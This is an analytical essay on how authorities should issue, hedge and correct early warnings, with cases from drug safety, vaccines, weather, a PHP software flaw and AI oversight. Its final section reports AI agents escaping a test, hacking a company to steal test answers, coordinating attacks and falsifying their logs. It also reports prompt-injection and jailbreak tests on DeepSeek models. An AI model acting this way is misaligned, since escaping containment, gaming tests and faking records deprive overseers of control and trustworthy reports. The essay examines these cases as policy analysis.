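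Within weeks of the White House autism briefing, doctors were ordering less Tylenol for pregnant emergency patients. Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett compared orders in US emergency departments with the number expected from earlier trends. From 22 September to 7 December 2025, orders for pregnant patients were 10% below expectation. Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 16% in the first month and reached 20% in the third week. HealthDay (2026) puts the difference at 22.5 orders per 1,000 visits, or about 2,000 orders over the 88,857 visits in the study. Orders for women who were not pregnant did not change significantly, so a general shift in prescribing is an unlikely explanation. ARY News' *Tylenol use dropped after Trump tied it to autism* adds that the drop seemed to fade after several weeks,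 possibly because medical organisations had publicly disagreed.

The acetaminophen figures do not show that people followed the speech and ignored the notice. A doctor who followed Makary's letter exactly would also have ordered less of the drug for mild fevers. Doctors still placed nine in ten of the expected orders, and the fall would have been far larger if everyone had obeyed "don't take it". The study also covers only emergency departments, where doctors decide what to order. The speech may have had more effect on women choosing at home whether to take a tablet, which the study did not measure.

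Leucovorin, a drug that officials at the same briefing presented as a treatment for many children with autism, is a better test. The FDA later approved it only for a rare deficiency of folate in the brain that can look like autism. New prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 were 71% higher than expected, and about 72% of them went to children with an autism diagnosis. Most families and doctors were evidently responding to the officials' broad claim rather than the narrow approval. In a commentary quoted in CIDRAP's *White House autism announcement triggers surge in online searches for leucovorin, Tylenol*, Barnett and Faust say the FDA's written announcement substantially corrected the speeches but got comparatively little media attention.

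Later research has made the link to autism look even weaker. A Danish study covered by Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) found that autism risk was unlikely to increase by more than 12%, and WSOC TV's *New review finds no link between Tylenol, autism or ADHD* (2026) reports a September review that found no evidence of a causal link. But the spoken advice was already bad in September 2025, because even a real risk would have had to be weighed against the risk of an untreated fever. Faust and Barnett did not measure whether any patients were harmed.

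### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and CDC recommended that doctors stop giving Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine while the agencies investigated a rare type of blood clot. They knew of six cases among more than 6.8 million doses. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died.

The announcement contained nearly all the parts of a good emergency message. The agencies gave the number of clot cases, called the clots extremely rare, and said outside experts would meet the next day. They told people vaccinated within the past three weeks to contact a doctor if they developed a severe headache, abdominal pain, leg pain or shortness of breath. They also warned doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous in these patients, advice that could save a life whether or not the pause was wise.

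The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April. By then they had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, among about 8 million doses. Because of the risk, the FDA restricted the vaccine in May 2022, mainly to people who could not or would not take a different one.

It is less clear whether the pause put people off vaccination altogether. COVID-19 vaccinations in the US peaked at an average of about 3.4 million doses a day in mid-April and fell by more than a third within a month. Johnson & Johnson had supplied less than 5% of all doses, so the loss of its vaccine explains little of the drop. But most people who were eager for a vaccine had already had one by then, and demand would probably have fallen anyway.

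Surveys from that month support both sides. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe dropped from 52% to 37% after the announcement, while confidence in the other vaccines remained steady. The health research organisation KFF found that 9% of unvaccinated adults said the news had made them less likely to want any COVID-19 vaccine. But in the same survey, 13% of all adults said they would definitely refuse vaccination, the same share as in March, so people who blamed the news for their reluctance may have been reluctant already.

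In most places, waiting did little harm because two other vaccines were plentiful. It was more harmful for people who were homeless or housebound, since clinics had relied on the paused vaccine, which needed only one visit. The national pause applied to everyone. The agencies could have recommended the other vaccines wherever they were available and let doctors offer the paused one, with a warning, to patients they might not see again.

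### Antidepressants: how a true warning can do harm

In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. That October the agency ordered manufacturers to add a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, and in 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25.

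The FDA did not tell young people to avoid antidepressants. It asked doctors to watch patients closely, especially in the first months of treatment. The warning could therefore prevent harm if doctors monitored more patients, and cause harm if fewer depressed people received treatment that would have helped them. Let m be the number of extra patients monitored and g the average harm that monitoring prevents. Let s be the number who go without treatment, and n the average net benefit they lose, after subtracting the drug's own risks. The warning helps overall only if

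m × g > s × n

A warning can be entirely accurate and still fail this test.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, used records from 11 US health plans to compare what happened after the warnings with a projection of earlier trends, a design known as an interrupted time series. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the projected level among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 22% above projection among adolescents (about two extra per 100,000) and 34% above it among young adults (about four extra per 100,000). Suicide deaths did not change detectably.

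Catherine Barber and two colleagues at Harvard objected that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts. Many attempts involve other drugs or methods, and some poisonings are accidents. National data on hospital treatment for self-harm and on attempts teenagers reported in surveys showed no matching rise. Antidepressant use had also been climbing quickly before the warnings, and if it was about to level off anyway, projecting that climb forward exaggerates the fall.

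Research on deaths has had similar problems. Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2007 that youth suicides in the US rose 14% between 2003 and 2004, as antidepressant prescriptions fell. Critics replied that most of the fall in prescriptions came in 2005, after the rise in suicides. In 2020 a team that included Lu estimated that there may have been 5,958 more suicides among young Americans by 2010 than expected from earlier trends. But youth suicides kept rising for years after antidepressant use had recovered, so something else was clearly raising them. None of these studies can show whether the people who died would have taken an antidepressant without the warning.

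Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 studies and kept the 11 with the strongest designs. Several found fewer visits for depression, fewer diagnoses and less treatment after the warnings. The only study that measured monitoring found no increase. The reviewers concluded that the warnings had probably done more harm than good and that the FDA should reconsider them. Some of the reviewers had also written the disputed studies, so the review was not independent.

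The fall in treatment is well supported, but the rise in suicidal behaviour remains in dispute. Even so, the finding on monitoring is troubling, because it suggests that m was close to zero and that the warning may never have produced its main intended benefit. Meanwhile, s was probably large. Closer monitoring takes a doctor's time over several months, whereas not prescribing takes no effort. If a warning makes the wrong response easier than the right one, many people will probably choose the easier one.

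### Advice that is safe to give early

These cases suggest a way to decide how firm early advice should be. Let p again be the probability that the suspected danger is real. Let S be what a person saves by following the advice if it is, k the cost of following it, and q any benefit that comes even if the suspicion is wrong. The advice is worthwhile when

p × S + q > k

If q is larger than k, the advice is right however small p is, and officials can give it on the first day without hedging. For example, a nurse who treats an unexplained pneumonia as infectious is also protected against influenza. When q is zero, as with advice to avoid one brand of a product, the advice can still be justified at a low p if k is low enough.

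Reversible advice keeps k small because people can stop following it once officials know more. This works only if officials correct the advice promptly and following it has not already caused permanent harm. A vaccine appointment postponed for ten days is easy to rebook, but if advice leads a pregnant woman to leave a fever untreated and the fever harms the pregnancy, correcting the advice will not undo the harm.

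| Advice | Cost if the suspicion is wrong | Reversible? | Useful if the suspected cause is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat unexplained pneumonia as infectious | Protective equipment and staff time | Yes | Yes, against other infections |
| Have a different COVID-19 vaccine | Low if one is available, high if not | Usually | Yes, against COVID-19 |
| See young patients more often after prescribing an antidepressant | Appointments | Yes | Yes, because depression itself raises the risk of suicide |
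| Avoid acetaminophen throughout pregnancy | Untreated fever and pain, or a riskier drug | Not always | No |
| Avoid antidepressants | Untreated depression | Not always | No |

Advice can be easy to follow and to reverse but still protect nobody from the real cause, as when Americans gave up tomatoes in 2008 while peppers were making people ill. Officials unsure of the source should add a step that helps against several possible sources, such as telling people with severe symptoms when to see a doctor.

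In the two harmful cases in the table, officials told people to give up a treatment. Officials who have doubts about a medicine should therefore name the alternative in the same sentence as the risk, or say that there isn't one. They should also tell patients not to stop a prescribed drug before speaking to a doctor. Stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and a frightened parent who reads only the headline may not know that.

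## False alarms, corrections and withdrawals

An authority that warns before it has proof will sometimes be wrong. Besides the immediate harm, which the threshold formula includes, a false alarm may make people less willing to act on the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. People often cite it as a reason to wait for stronger evidence, so authorities need to know how large the effect is and how to limit it.

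### Do people stop listening?

Psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms in a 2015 experiment about icy roads. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. Salting cost money, but a freeze on unsalted roads brought a much larger penalty. The researchers varied the rate of false alarms between groups. A false alarm was a night when the program recommended salting but the temperature stayed above freezing.

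Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* reports that false alarms contributed to people ignoring the advice. But making false alarms slightly rarer did not significantly improve compliance, and participants made worse decisions both when false alarms were very common and when they were very rare. A program that avoids nearly all false alarms can recommend salting roads only when a freeze is almost certain, so it will miss other nights that turn icy.

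Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions, perhaps because a mild night looks less like a mistake after a 40% forecast than after an unqualified instruction to salt.

People also ignore warnings for reasons unrelated to false alarms. As Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents did not obey mandatory evacuation orders, despite official warnings of "certain death". LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, suggests that people are inclined to gamble when every choice involves a loss, so they may stay in the hope of losing nothing rather than accept the definite loss of leaving.

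In a 2009 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for the cry-wolf effect in casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas by their false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. After allowing for other differences, they found that where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They also found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties by about the same amount, and concluded that forecasters could not have reduced casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

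This is the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, but it is indirect. Nobody observed whether the people who died had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

Survey results are more mixed. In 1996, two hurricanes led to evacuation orders in South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the first false alarm played little part in residents' decisions about the second hurricane. In 2019, Lim, Liu and Egnoto reported four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern US and found that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action.

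The actual false alarm ratio, which a weather service can calculate from its records, may be only weakly related to the ratio people perceive. Lim's team found no correlation between the two, and residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Surprisingly, those who perceived more false alarms were more likely to say they took shelter. Trainor and colleagues also found in 2015 that county ratios did not predict perceptions, but people in counties with higher ratios responded less. Ripberger and colleagues found the same year that perceptions partly reflected experience, and that people who considered the warnings inaccurate trusted the weather service less.

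People define false alarms differently, which causes some confusion. If a tornado touches down 15 kilometres away, the forecaster may count the warning as a success, while a family that spent an hour in the basement may count it as a false alarm.

The cry-wolf effect is real in some settings but too uncertain to justify a general policy of delaying warnings. An authority that raises its warning threshold slightly to preserve trust may miss more dangers without getting more people to follow its warnings. Scam alerts and recalls differ from tornado warnings because most readers never find out whether the firm was guilty. The share of these warnings that they think are false alarms probably depends mostly on which mistakes reach the news.

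### When the facts change

Two experiments tested whether admitting uncertainty at the start protects an authority that later has to change its message. In the first, which Charlotte Dries describes in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, 800 people read a fictitious statement from a health authority that there was no apparent link between a new COVID-19 vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no uncertainty. Another called the finding uncertain without explaining why. A third attributed the uncertainty to the small number of people vaccinated so far, and a fourth to the difficulty of tracking patients.

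Participants then saw new evidence that the statement had been wrong. Those who had read an admission of doubt lost less trust in the authority, and explaining the doubt did not appear to do harm. The participants were mostly young, educated and used to the internet, and Dries herself calls the setup very artificial.

The second experiment took place in December 2020, as Britain began vaccinating people against COVID-19. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns gave 2,165 British adults a figure for either the safety or the effectiveness of a hypothetical vaccine. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a range around it. The range did not significantly reduce people's belief in the figure or their willingness to be vaccinated.

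Everyone then received an update that was worse than the original figure but just inside the range. Seeing the range beforehand reduced, but did not eliminate, the update's negative effect on people's view of the vaccine and their willingness to have it. This benefit depended on the range being wide enough to include the bad news, and Stedtnitz and colleagues did not test outcomes outside it.

In both experiments, people heard about the uncertainty before the facts changed. An authority that first mentions uncertainty when it withdraws a warning cannot expect the same benefit. A vague "may" in the original warning might not help either, because many readers do not notice the word.

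Both experiments began with good news that later got worse, so neither tested a false alarm, which begins with bad news that later gets better. The road-salt experiment is closer to a false alarm, and it also suggests that stating the odds helps. If so, an authority that expresses doubt early loses a little credibility at once but loses less if it proves wrong. This is most valuable for an authority with a low warning threshold, which should expect many false alarms and would be unwise to word its warnings as though they were certain.

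### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, governments around the world warned about two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites whose language is known. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

The first signs of the PHP security problems date from 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A developer noticed one of the problems while fixing another, but nobody knew how an attacker could exploit it. The security team could not agree on a fix and feared choosing the wrong one, so work stalled for months. The foundation, a non-profit that pays developers to maintain PHP, calls this delay "a structural failure".

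AI-assisted security research then showed how serious the problem was, and OpenAI and Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported this separately on 11 August 2026. Developers worked on a fix for the next ten weeks without telling the public. Secrecy made sense here because attackers also learn from a warning about a software flaw, and until a patch exists most users can do little in response except go offline.

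- 17 October: Attackers are already probing for the flaws, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports.
- 20 October: At about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' official reference numbers begin circulating online. A post on a technology forum says that they allow attackers to take over servers.
- 21 October: PHP's developers release the patches at 13:30 UTC, half an hour ahead of the time they had announced after the leak. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tells organisations to patch immediately.
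- 22 October: The internet company Cloudflare has counted millions of attempted attacks. German, Dutch and Japanese officials have not seen one succeed.
- 24 October: Attackers take control of decoy servers that a researcher had set up to attract them.
- 26 October: CISA adds both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gives federal civilian agencies until 29 October to fix them.
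- 29 October: The security firm GreyNoise says it has seen at least six successful attacks.

Authorities had less than a day between the leak of the PHP vulnerabilities and the patches. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) describes emergency advisories from the EU's computer emergency team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, the NCSC told organisations to find all systems running PHP, prepare to update them and consider taking offline any they could not fix quickly. It gave the expected release time, warned that the patches might come earlier and promised to update the page.

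In its advisory of 21 October, the US National Security Agency hedged its factual claims but not its main advice. NSA (2026) wrote that the flaws "could allow" attackers to take control of servers and that attackers were "likely to weaponize" them, but it called for immediate patching across the US government and recommended taking systems offline if an immediate update was not feasible. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reports that CISA was equally firm about patching while stating that it had not yet observed any exploitation. Unlike WHO's tweet about "no clear evidence" of spread between people, CISA's statement came with instructions that made sense whether or not attacks had begun.

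### What counts as an attack

CISA declined to say what kind of exploitation had led it to add the flaws to its catalogue. A spokesperson instead pointed to the catalogue's rules, which count both failed attempts and successful attacks as "active exploitation" (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). By that definition, the millions of failed attempts would have been enough to list the flaws.

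The definition is reasonable for deciding which flaws agencies must patch first, because a failed attempt shows that someone is trying to exploit the flaw, but it works badly as public information. The headline of Greig's article in The Record referred to "exploitation attempts". *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) credited CISA with confirming success, which the catalogue entry alone did not show. CISA could have prevented this by stating which of four things it had evidence of: attempts, success against a decoy, success against a real server, or harm to a victim.

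The decoy attacks were good evidence of the second. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that attackers ran commands on three decoys belonging to Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Karimi cautioned that his setup made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere, and his evidence concerned only one of the two flaws. Even so, Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at another company, called the evidence the best confirmation he had seen.

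Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, each announced successful exploitation and then retracted the announcement. Dream, an Israeli security company, said an attacker had combined the flaws with another vulnerability to take over 25 servers, some linked to the US government. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports this as an allegation, which Dream supports with attack tools and logs it says it recovered.

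Partial corrections also left contradictory versions in circulation. The headline of The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) mentions only attempts, but the page's description for search engines and social media states that attackers obtained password data from a European government body. Someone who sees only the description gets a much more alarming story than someone who reads the headline.

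### Was it an overreaction?

By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a "real emergency or mass hysteria". Japanese banks and airlines had taken services offline, as had dozens of governments and businesses elsewhere, but the feared wave of break-ins had not appeared by the end of October.

One defence of the warnings is that they worked. By 27 October, Censys, which scans the internet, had found that owners had patched more than 10 million of 42 million exposed PHP services, or about 24%. Infosecurity Magazine, citing Moody's, had reported just before the patches that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If owners normally patched half their systems in three months at a steady rate, they would have patched about 3% in six days. So the response was probably much faster than usual, although hosting companies can update many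 sites at once and some owners would have hurried without any official warning.

Patching cannot explain most of the calm, however. About three-quarters of the services were still unpatched, and if attackers had chosen targets at random, leaving the rest unpatched too would have increased break-ins by only about 31%, turning GreyNoise's six successes into eight. The true effect was probably larger, because owners of the most valuable servers may have patched first, gone offline or used firewalls. But the main reason for the calm seems to be that the flaws were hard to exploit. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said officials had expected attackers to move much faster (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

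A successful warning and a false alarm can both end with very few victims. They differ in what happens to people who did not follow the advice. Let N be the number of exposed servers, a the share that owners patched because of the warning, and u and v the chances of a break-in on an unpatched and a patched server. The warning prevents about

N × a × (u − v)

break-ins. Suppose the warnings led owners to patch an extra 10% of the 42 million services, and that patching removes the risk entirely. If one unpatched service in a thousand would have suffered a break-in, the warnings prevented 4,200. If the chance was one in a million, they prevented about four. Investigators can estimate u by comparing patched and unpatched servers of similar age, location and value, or by watching decoys that nobody patches.

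To estimate a warning's effect, an agency needs to know what owners would have done without it. In 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, Durumeric and colleagues emailed the operators of a random half of a group of vulnerable networks and contacted the rest about a week later. By then, 39.5% of the first half had started patching, compared with 26.8% of the second. A cybersecurity agency that cannot email everyone at once could send its notices in random order and measure their effect in the same way, with little extra work.

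These comparisons measure how much good a warning did, not whether officials were right to issue it. By 21 October, researchers had shown that an attacker could take over a server with default settings. Matt Suiche, a researcher at a security start-up, said his team had built a working attack in less than a day. A high estimate of the danger was reasonable on that evidence, even if the estimate later proved too high.

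The charge of overreaction is also stronger against the advice to take websites offline than against the advice to patch. Owners had to install the patches eventually, so doing it that week mainly meant overtime and some risk of breaking a site. A patched server also stays protected if attackers learn to exploit the flaws months later. In a note a week after the release, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria attributed the calm to luck "so far", since at least two companies apparently had unpublished working attacks. Taking a bank's website offline is much more expensive and protects it only while it stays offline. Advice to do so was easiest to justify in the hours before the patches came out, and later only for exposed systems that owners could not update.

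PHP2Shell may yet provide a test of the cry-wolf effect. In November, PHP's developers prepared patches for another critical flaw (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Researchers could compare the November response of organisations that shut down their sites in October with that of similar organisations that only patched. If the first group responded more slowly, the costly false alarm would be a plausible cause. Slower patching overall would not be enough to show that people had stopped listening, because the new flaw attracted less publicity.

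### How to correct a warning

A correction has to reach people who acted on the old warning, people who are only now finding it, and anyone the warning harmed. Most authorities can issue such corrections without new legal powers.

Every version of a warning should carry a date and a number, and earlier versions should stay available. CISA's statement that it had not observed exploitation was out of date within a week. A reader who finds such a statement in a copied advisory needs to know when officials wrote it and whether a newer version exists. Editing the page without notice also makes it harder for the authority to defend itself, because nobody can see what it knew when it issued the first warning.

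A correction should explain what changed and why. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read that a warehouse fire had started near carelessly stored paint and gas cylinders, and later that the storage cupboard had been empty. Many kept blaming the paint and gas, but fewer did when the correction gave another cause. "Peppers, not tomatoes, are making people ill" should therefore work better than "We have withdrawn our advice on tomatoes", if officials know the real cause. If they don't, they should say which evidence proved unreliable.

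Corrections also need the same prominence as the original warning. US law already requires this when the CPSC retracts inaccurate information. An authority cannot make newspapers cover a correction, but it can send it to the journalists and subscribers who received the warning, put it at the top of the original page and update the summary that search engines display. Germany's Constitutional Court held in its 2002 wine decision that an authority acts unlawfully if it fails to correct a false statement that still matters to the market.

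An expiry date protects people from relying on a warning that nobody is checking. By that date, officials should renew, change or withdraw the warning. Advice to keep a website offline might expire after a day, and an alert about a firm after several months. An expired page should stay online and show when the authority last checked the facts.

Anyone wrongly named needs to be explicitly cleared. When the FCA removed the insolvency practitioner's company from its Warning List after 106 days, a bank or customer could not tell from the removal alone whether the suspected link had ever existed. An authority can remove a firm because it was innocent, because it has closed or because there is no longer enough evidence. The authority should state which reason applies and give the firm a signed notice to show its customers.

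For an imaginary company whose address fraudsters had copied, the correction could read:

- Correction, 12 March, 10:00. This replaces our warning of 3 March, which remains available below.
- We wrote that Example Ltd was connected to a fraudulent investment website. That was wrong. The website's operators had copied Example Ltd's address from a public register.
- We have found no connection between Example Ltd and the website, and we apologise to the company.
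- The website is still fraudulent. Do not send it money. If you have already paid, contact your bank now.
- We will check this notice again by 12 April.

The third line clears the company of the accusation without recommending its services. If investigators are still unsure about the link, the authority should say only that its evidence no longer supports the warning. The company would want more, but having to retract a full clearance later would do more damage than issuing a limited one.

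## A warning procedure for bodies that oversee AI

None of the main AI laws in the EU or the US sets a deadline for warning the public after someone reports a dangerous incident. The authorities that receive these reports keep most of them confidential, and the institutes that publish test results have no legal right to receive the reports.

### Who can warn the public

| Body | What reaches it | How fast | What it can publish | What it has to protect |
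|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Its findings and enforcement measures | Trade secrets, security, investigations |
| EU national authorities | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest | Warnings to users, which they can also order companies to give | The same |
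| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Whatever developers choose to share | No deadline | Evaluations and guidance | Trade secrets, terms agreed with developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever developers choose to share | No deadline | Research and test results | Information given in confidence |
| California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | A yearly anonymised report from 2027 | Trade secrets, security, reports on internal use of models |
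| New York's DIGIT office, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A yearly anonymised report from 2028 | The same |

The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. Under the voluntary code, they send a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death and within 15 for other serious harm. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a "qualified alert" about a model, but the AI Act has no matching procedure for alerting the public. National authorities will probably see few reports for now, because the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the main rules for high-risk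 systems until at least December 2027.

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, and the AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science department, are not regulators and test unreleased models only when developers let them. An institute that publishes a warning damaging to a developer could lose access to that developer's next model, which gives its staff a reason to hedge apart from the risk of libel.

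California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (text reproduced by Counsel Stack; New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). For other critical incidents, California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours. Harm that doubles every three days would grow 32-fold in 15 days but only double in 72 hours.

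Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The exemption lets an agency withhold a document, but doesn't itself forbid officials from telling the public about the danger. But officials who have no express duty to warn, and are instructed to consider trade secrets, will probably say nothing. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of the reports are unclear. Officials may pass reports to other government bodies, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

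Members of the public can also report incidents in California, through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), is just starting up and made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries reviewed in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

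### An incident below the reporting threshold

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of an internal test, gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were communicating, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The agents had falsified parts of some of their activity logs.

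A Cal OES official told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law covers theft of a model and loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state did not treat faking logs as enough, although it sounds close to this last category.

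The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom OpenAI had given access. The investigators had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response worked. Voluntary disclosure was much better than silence, but OpenAI decided what outsiders could investigate.

An authority that learns of a failure only after someone is hurt can give others little advance warning. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on adding a range of loss-of-control incidents to the definition. The resulting recommendations, announced on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Neither was law at the time.

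Wider reporting would also bring in more minor cases, so officials would need a way to sort them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists triage of incident information among the design choices California still has to make.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models. In one experiment, testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using leading US models. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

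CAISI could state these results without a "may" because its staff had counted them. But CAISI specified that the hijacked agents were working in a simulated environment, so no real user had lost a password or received malware. The tests are strong evidence that the model was easy to misuse, but no evidence that DeepSeek intended this.

In an accompanying statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, saying the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A comparison of a few models cannot support a claim about every foreign developer, and an American model with equally weak safeguards would expose its users to the same attack. Users needed narrower advice, such as not to give an agent built on this model access to passwords or email.

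The results also aged quickly, since DeepSeek had released a newer experimental model the day before CAISI published them. CAISI could download the models without DeepSeek's cooperation, but asking the company for a short reply would have been an easy way to find out which versions users were about to adopt. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. A series of evaluations can become a useful warning system if each one includes the model version, the date and results from the same tests on American models.

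### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the US models that each had targeted. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying the distillation had gone on "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024.

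The main qualification concerned the technique. In the summary by gHale (2026), in *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies*, distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique" in research, but these companies' use of it was "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". The accusation combines four claims that need different evidence:

- Somebody collected outputs from US models on a large scale. Developers' records of accounts and queries could show this.
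- A particular company was behind it. Investigators would have to trace payments, network addresses or staff, or find signs of the outputs in the company's own models.
- The company acted maliciously. That depends on what it knew and which restrictions it evaded.
- Distillation is at the core of the companies' development strategy. Records of queries cannot establish this, because they don't show how the companies would have done without it.

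The last claim is the hardest to support. Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against its model Claude to seven Chinese laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures do not measure how widespread distillation is in China. Reuters reported in November that two people familiar with Chinese developers considered distillation one of several factors in the developers' progress.

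In July talks, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported. The American agencies agree that it can be legitimate, so this defense doesn't settle whether the six companies evaded restrictions on US models. A company's own reply would be more useful if it addressed particular accounts and dates, and an authority can invite such a reply only by sharing some of its evidence.

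The advisory is useful mainly to American developers, who can look for similar activity and block it. Ordinary users of DeepSeek or Alibaba models have no reason to act on it, because copying a competitor's outputs does not make a model dangerous to its users. Some people will still read an accusation by three security agencies as a safety warning. The agencies could have prevented this by saying in one sentence that they had not assessed whether the products were safe to use.

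### Learning of a risk from the press

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. It also reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

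Readers could not tell from this how many employees were worried, which tests had gone badly or whether anyone outside the companies was in danger. Cal OES might have been able to find out, because SB 53 requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But Cal OES has to restrict those summaries to staff who need them, so the public heard about the employees' fears without getting any official assessment.

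A public notice would have had limited value here, since people at home can't protect themselves from a model they can't access. Legislators, other governments and the companies that host the developers' computers could act, so the first warning should go to them. SB 53 lets Cal OES send incident reports and reports from developers' employees to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but this permission does not cover the summaries of internal risk. If lawmakers extended it to the summaries, Cal OES could warn those bodies first. It could then tell the public that it had received assessments of this risk, whom it had informed and when it would say more, without describing the models.

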